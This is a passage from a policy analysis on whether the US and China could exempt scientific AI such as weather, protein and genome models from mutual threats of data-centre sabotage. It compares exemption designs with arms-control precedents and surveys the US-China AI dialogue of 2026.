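It matters a great deal whether an exemption covers a whole data centre or only the scientific work inside it. Suppose a Chinese data centre is training a protein model in one hall and a forbidden general-purpose model in the next. If the United States cuts the power, it destroys work it promised to protect. If it has promised to leave the whole site alone, the forbidden project is safe as long as the protein researchers stay, and China has a reason to put a few scientists in every important data centre.

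A building is the simplest thing to exempt, because both sides can put it on a map and a military planner can remove it from a target list. A large building is also the most dangerous thing to exempt, because its owner could change its use within a day. Limiting the size of exempt sites would reduce this risk. By the formula above, a site with 320 H100s would take a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and a century to reach 10^27, so a rival could exempt it with little concern about its use. But many groups need larger machines, and inspectors would have to check that owners were not linking small sites together.

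Scher and colleagues propose that states avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except those that support the chips. They cite as precedent the 1991 START I arms treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. However, they call the rule "not strictly necessary" in their notes, because owners often house the two together today and separating them might be more trouble than monitoring them together.

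The rule would also fail to separate scientific AI from other AI, as a scientific exemption requires. It would distinguish a conventional climate simulation on ordinary processors from AI, but it would put a genome model in the same category as a chatbot. To separate those two, states would have to give scientific AI its own buildings. That would be expensive, and the Genesis Mission is doing the opposite by connecting machines so that more people can share them.

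Exempting a particular training run matches the purpose better. The owner declares the model, the data and the number of chips, and the promise covers only that run. But a rival can keep this promise only if its sabotage is equally selective. Malicious code might spoil one model without affecting others, although code sometimes spreads further than intended. A power cut or a missile would affect every run in the building. Exempting runs on shared machines would therefore rule out the higher rungs of the escalation ladder at those sites, unless the rival broke its promise. The power experiments show why such an exemption would also be hard to verify.

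A finished model is much easier to identify. Its weights are a fixed file, so the owner can register a short digital fingerprint of it and an inspector can later check that the file hasn't changed. Scher and colleagues warn that it is harder to verify that an existing AI is not doing dangerous work than to verify that nobody is creating a new one. They are concerned with general models, which can do many kinds of work, whereas a weather model can only forecast the weather.

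The drawback is that a finished model needs the protection least, since its owner can keep copies elsewhere. A weather service could move a forecaster like AIFS out of a large data centre, and rivals would then have one fewer innocent user to worry about at the shared site. The Arc Institute could also move the finished Evo 2, but not the 2,000 chips it would need to train a replacement.

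## Forms an exemption could take, and whether it would hold

Finished models are the easiest to exempt, but scientists mostly need protection for training new ones. Whether an exemption covers training depends on its wording, and states could choose among five forms.

  * **A blanket category.** A state promises not to attack "scientific AI".
  * **A named list.** Two governments exchange lists of particular models and the sites that train them, and each promises to leave the other's alone.
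  * **A compute ceiling with single-domain data.** The promise covers any model trained with less than, say, 10^25 FLOP on data from one science, with no general text.
  * **A conditional exemption.** The promise covers a project while its owner meets stated conditions, such as using no general-purpose model stronger than those already public, and ends when the owner stops meeting them.
  * **Deliberate ambiguity.** Governments declare no exemption and let their rivals guess that nobody would bother to attack a weather model.

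The table applies each form of exemption to the six systems used earlier to compare definitions. It assumes that the genome model's training data leave out viruses that infect people or livestock, that the cell-biology model started from a language model anyone can download, and that the research agent runs on a frontier model. On these assumptions, four of the systems deserve protection. The research agent and the chip-design system do not, because both can help build stronger general-purpose AI. "Wrongly threatened" means that the owner of a harmless system still has reason to fear an attack.

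| System | Blanket category | Named list | Ceiling and single-domain data | Conditional exemption | Deliberate ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Probably safe |
| Protein-structure predictor | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Probably safe |
| Genome model | Protected | Wrongly threatened | Protected | Protected if open to inspection | Wrongly threatened |
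| Cell-biology model on a language model | Protected | Wrongly threatened | Wrongly threatened | Protected | Wrongly threatened |
| Research agent | Wrongly protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Chip-design system | Wrongly protected | Not protected | Wrongly protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The blanket category exempts every harmless system, but it also exempts dangerous ones. The owner of a research agent could truthfully say that it plans chemistry experiments, even if the language model inside it also wrote code for its own successor. The category would also cover the submarine-finder, since underwater acoustics is a science.

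A list of named systems would lead to the opposite mistakes. Two governments would agree to list a system only if both knew it well, so AlphaFold would probably be listed early and a new genome model would have to wait. Lists also go out of date. ECMWF launched the second version of AIFS fifteen months after the first became operational. A list that named only the first version would protect a model that ECMWF had replaced, but one that named AIFS in general would let an owner run different software under the same name.

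A compute ceiling combined with a single-domain data requirement needs less negotiation, because owners can check in advance whether they qualify. It excludes C2S-Scale, which was trained on text, even though that model poses little threat to a rival. It also admits the chip-design system, which is trained only on circuits, and the submarine-detection system, which is trained only on ocean and sonar data. Lowering the ceiling would be a poor way to exclude these two, since specialised models like them can be useful without much compute. States would have to add a short list of excluded fields, such as chip design, weapons physics and submarine detection.

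Only the conditional exemption gets all six right, partly because the table assumes somebody can check the conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the conditions under which states might relax a treaty's limits on training, and his reasoning applies here. A condition that tracks the danger closely is generally harder to verify. For example, an inspector can check "trained on no general text" against the training records, but that condition is only loosely related to the danger. "Does not help anyone build a stronger general-purpose model" describes the danger well, but two governments could argue for years about whether a system meets it. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying a condition, whatever its purpose.

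States would also have to decide how much notice to give before ending a conditional promise. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty on AI limits, based partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That would be too long for an exemption, because a cheat with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days, before the protection ran out. A few days' notice would still give an honest owner time to produce its records.

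The conditions could also cover what the owner's government does elsewhere. A government that began an intelligence recursion would then lose the exemption for its weather and protein models. That would strengthen deterrence but leave scientific work less protected, and a rival that already wanted to damage a laboratory could use the other project as an excuse.

Deliberate ambiguity requires no spending or inspectors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They are referring to AI development in general, with exceptions for cases such as an obvious intelligence explosion. If they are right, scientific laboratories are already fairly safe from missiles. But a rival could still use covert sabotage, which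 falls well short of war, and a laboratory that models viral proteins on 2,000 chips looks less harmless than a weather service.

### Does deterrence need exact lines?

How precise an exemption has to be depends partly on how precise the threats have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence requires exact red lines, meaning thresholds announced in advance that would trigger sabotage if crossed. They describe deterrence as a way of shaping a rival's perception of risk. Exact lines can do that, but so can vagueness and continuing talks. American generals, for example, have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test it. Talks can gradually clarify how each side would react to particular developments. If the talks fail, a mild act of sabotage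 can show a rival that it has gone too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss exemptions for science, but their view suggests that states could start with a loose one, such as a statement that ordinary weather and protein research is not a target, and refine it case by case. Vagueness helps a threat work, because a government that is unsure where the threat begins will keep well away from the forbidden project. The same caution is a problem for an exemption, since scientists who are unsure what it covers may give up the large genome models it was meant to protect.

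Their comparison with law is more helpful to an exemption. They point out that terms such as "reasonable" constrain people without being exactly defined, and that tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, is unusually fragile. An exemption is like a tax deduction because people will rearrange their affairs to qualify for it. This suggests that an exemption should combine exact numbers with a looser standard that lets a rival reject an obvious abuse.

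Researchers quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Another, a former frontier lab employee, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A compute ceiling is similarly trustworthy, but it is also a crude guide to whether a system is dangerous.

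Other critics doubt that the threats would work at all. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates objections he made earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious threshold for starting an attack. Each side would study the other's AI work with something close to paranoia. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one state absolute dominance.

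He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress at all, while each makes its computing and infrastructure harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. Mazarr doesn't say so, but a general promise would cover genome models along with all other AI, so science would need no category of its own and nobody would have to define narrowness. On this view, a separate exemption might even do harm by conceding that other AI projects are fair targets. An exemption could still be a useful first step, since Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

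David Abecassis of MIRI thinks threats might work if they applied much earlier. He considers fully automated AI research a poor red line because it comes only just before the danger and is hard for outsiders to see. He would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, and he accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. By inference, his approach makes a scientific exemption both more necessary and harder to grant. A large protein project would cross such a line just as a large chatbot project would, and the line is easy to monitor only because inspectors can ignore what the chips are for. The draft treaty he later helped write addresses this with carve-outs.

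Abecassis also raises a possibility that is worse for science. A state that can't see inside its rival's AI projects might try to force the rival to accept inspections by threatening projects that are not destabilizing, or targets that have nothing to do with AI. He calls this unprecedented and likens it to blackmail. A government using this strategy would not want to exempt harmless laboratories, because the threat would depend on their owners wanting to keep them.

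In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney multiplies three rough probabilities (70%, 60% and 60%) and estimates about a one in four chance that MAIM would slow AI substantially. The lack of a sharp threshold is among his reasons for doubt, though he thinks vague warnings can still deter. He considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes. If he is right, an exemption would mostly have to prevent cyberattacks, which are the hardest violations to prove because a laboratory whose training run fails may not know whether to blame a rival, a criminal or its own engineers.

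Everyone who could break a promised exemption must also know about it. *Against racing to AGI* cites a saying from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. For example, a president might exempt protein research, while a cyber unit that hadn't been told left in place the code it had planted years earlier in a protein laboratory's network.

Better security could protect laboratories from such intruders, but it might weaken the wider deterrent. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that mutual threats of sabotage remain stable only while states can see into each other's projects and damage them. The main projects need security good enough to keep their models away from terrorists but poor enough to let rival governments in. A laboratory with dangerous viral data should be much more secure than those projects, so its owner would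 have to invite a rival to see what it could no longer learn by spying.

### Peaceful purposes in arms control

Any exemption gives governments a reason to describe forbidden work as science. Arms-control treaties have long had the same problem, and efforts to address it have had mixed results.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes". States that use this right must keep their promise not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, and those without such weapons must accept inspections. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. But centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so a government can come close to building a bomb without breaking the treaty. North Korea joined the treaty, quarrelled with the inspectors and announced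 its withdrawal in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still tested a weapon in 2006.

The right to peaceful nuclear energy has not reliably protected countries from attack either. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was subject to international inspection. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites that Iran said it had a treaty right to operate. The day before the first attacks, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. A promise to spare scientific AI would probably be similarly hard to sustain if the AI's owner stopped answering questions.

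Inspecting uranium is also easier than inspecting software. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, and anyone who wants to enrich it further needs an enrichment plant. A model's owner could copy its weights to a portable drive and retrain the copy elsewhere, and an inspector who returned would find nothing missing. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium than weights are, because inspectors can count them.

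Peaceful nuclear explosions were a harder case. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and release natural gas, but the devices needed for this work could also be used as bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire any "nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. In return, it promises them a share of the benefits of peaceful explosions.

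India never joined the treaty. Canada had supplied it with a research reactor, which India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned that Canada would reconsider its help if India used Canadian material in an explosive device. India still exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor in May 1974, and said that it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, a scientist who had helped lead the project, admitted that the device had been a bomb.

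A promise to spare "scientific AI" would allow the same manoeuvre with less risk of discovery. India announced its nuclear test, and seismographs abroad recorded it, but no comparable signal would reveal that someone had used a genome project's chips to train a general-purpose model.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Either could have evaded this limit by relabelling a larger test as peaceful, so their Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 made relabelling pointless by applying the same limit to each individual explosion outside the weapons test sites. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could verify the size of each one, with observers present. The treaty entered into force in 1990, after both countries had stopped carrying out peaceful explosions. The Comprehensive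 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose.

The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty is the best precedent for a compute limit that applies to protein models and chatbots alike and requires observers above a certain size. Under such a limit, developers would gain nothing by calling a chatbot a protein model. But they get more capability from the same compute each year, whereas an explosion at the treaty's 150-kiloton limit does as much damage today as it did in 1976. A common limit would also sacrifice more than the treaty did, because far more people would miss better protein models than miss canals dug with nuclear explosives.

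The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The convention also lists particular chemicals and provides for inspections of declared factories. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

The general rule covers chemicals that are not on the lists. Chlorine is unlisted because industry uses so much of it, but the rule still makes it illegal to use as a weapon. International investigators found that Syrian government forces had used it as one after Syria joined the treaty in 2013, so the rule did not prevent such attacks. The rule also covered the Novichok nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, a year before member states agreed to add such agents to the lists. An exemption for science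 could similarly combine a list of systems with a general rule about their use.

The test of quantity is harder to apply to software, because anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand. The test could apply to hardware instead. A protein laboratory would struggle to justify using 100,000 H100 chips for a year, because that many chips could complete the largest biological training runs so far in a few hours.

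The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule, which permits germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" but provides no inspectors. The convention did not stop the secret Soviet programme. An exemption that relied only on an owner's description of a system's purpose would have the same weakness, and would be worse in one respect, because someone can repurpose a model without building a new laboratory.

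The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, objects to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest over AI as a competition for inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This objection is stronger against a treaty that limits AI as a whole than against an exemption for systems with few uses, and it also supports the idea of counting chips.

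All these treaties limit what states may build. The closest precedent for a promise not to attack is a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan to spare each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates every January since 1992, and continued to do so after their 1999 war at Kargil. The agreement covers enrichment plants as well as power stations, so neither country has to prove that a listed site is peaceful.

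This is encouraging for a named list, since two bitter enemies have maintained one for decades without inspections. But an attack on a reactor could spread radiation over the attacker's own territory, which is a good reason to keep the promise, and cutting the power to a data centre carries no such risk. A data centre can also be repurposed much faster than a reactor, because the chips that trained a protein model yesterday can start training a chatbot today.

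### Is an exemption worth the abuse?

The best reason to accept some abuse of an exemption is that people depend on the research it protects. Sabotage of a shared data centre could delay research on a vaccine by months. Even without an attack, fear of one would encourage scientists to hide their machines, publish less and turn away foreign colleagues, and this secrecy would make rivals more suspicious.

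An exemption would also make restraint easier for governments to accept. Suppose a government values a forbidden project at three times the AI work it would keep by holding back. The formula from the discussion of assurances implies that it will hold back only if it expects more than a 75% chance of being attacked for going ahead. If secure access to scientific AI raised the value of the permitted work by half, that threshold would fall to 67%. The gain is modest, and it depends on the government also losing the permitted work if it breaks the rules.

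Threats would also cover fewer targets. A military planner who excluded small sites and scientific projects that had been inspected could concentrate on the largest data centres, and intelligence officers would have more time to study each one before recommending an attack. This partly answers the RAND researchers' objection that there are too many targets to hit, although a forbidden project might be hidden among those excluded.

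The main drawback of an exemption is that forbidden training runs could hide among the exempt sites. Suppose 200 exempt sites are big enough to train a frontier model, and inspectors visit 20 of them at random each month. A forbidden run that takes four months has about a 34% chance of being visited (1 − 0.9^4). With only 60 such sites, the chance would rise to 80%, though inspectors would still have to recognise what they saw. States should therefore exempt few large sites, but they can be more generous with small ones, which are too slow to train a frontier model.

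A promise to spare some projects could also imply that everything else may be attacked. If the United States exempted protein models, a Chinese company that ran a translation service might reasonably wonder whether its own data centre could now be attacked, and an American general might wonder the same. The UN Charter already forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A careless exemption could seem to weaken that rule by treating the remaining sites as legitimate targets.

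Drafters of the laws of war faced a similar problem in 1899 and adopted the Martens clause, which states that people keep the protection of general principles of law in cases the text doesn't cover. An exemption for science could likewise state that leaving a system out does not give anyone permission to attack it. This would have no downside and would deprive an attacker of one excuse, but it would do little to reassure a government that already expected an attack.

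The benefits of an exemption seem to outweigh the risk of abuse for small sites and finished scientific models, where a cheat would gain little. For large training runs, the benefits outweigh the risk only if inspectors can examine the data and code on site. Without that access, the rival would have to trust the stated purpose of the run, as Canada trusted India's stated purpose.

### What governments had said by December 2026

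The United States and China now have a forum where they could discuss such a promise. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, the presidents also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

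The White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its announcement uses "super intelligence" for the emerging technologies that the agreement covers, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The announcement does not specify which incidents would justify using the communication channel or what information the two sides would share. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording but continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

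The American term makes an exemption harder to express. Trump wrote after the summit that "super intelligence" was a more accurate name for artificial intelligence. A weather model is not superintelligence in the usual sense, but if officials use the two terms interchangeably, they lose a distinction that an exemption would need.

The topics they have mentioned mostly concern misuse and loss of control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Discussing biological weapons could bring some narrow design tools into the talks as dangers rather than as systems to protect.

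Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two countries also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen later that month to advance the dialogue. None of these reported statements distinguishes scientific from general-purpose AI or contains a promise to spare either from sabotage.

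Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord binds no foreign government, and its reported terms make no separate provision for scientific models.

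A negotiated exemption with inspectors therefore looks some way off. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on which ones to pass on.

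The channel could still help scientific projects before the two governments agree on what counts as narrow. If a protein laboratory's computers failed suspiciously, its government could ask the other side for an explanation before retaliating. A government alarmed by a large new genome project could ask what the chips were for. The answer might be false, but the owner could offer evidence for it, and even a short delay would give both sides time to check.
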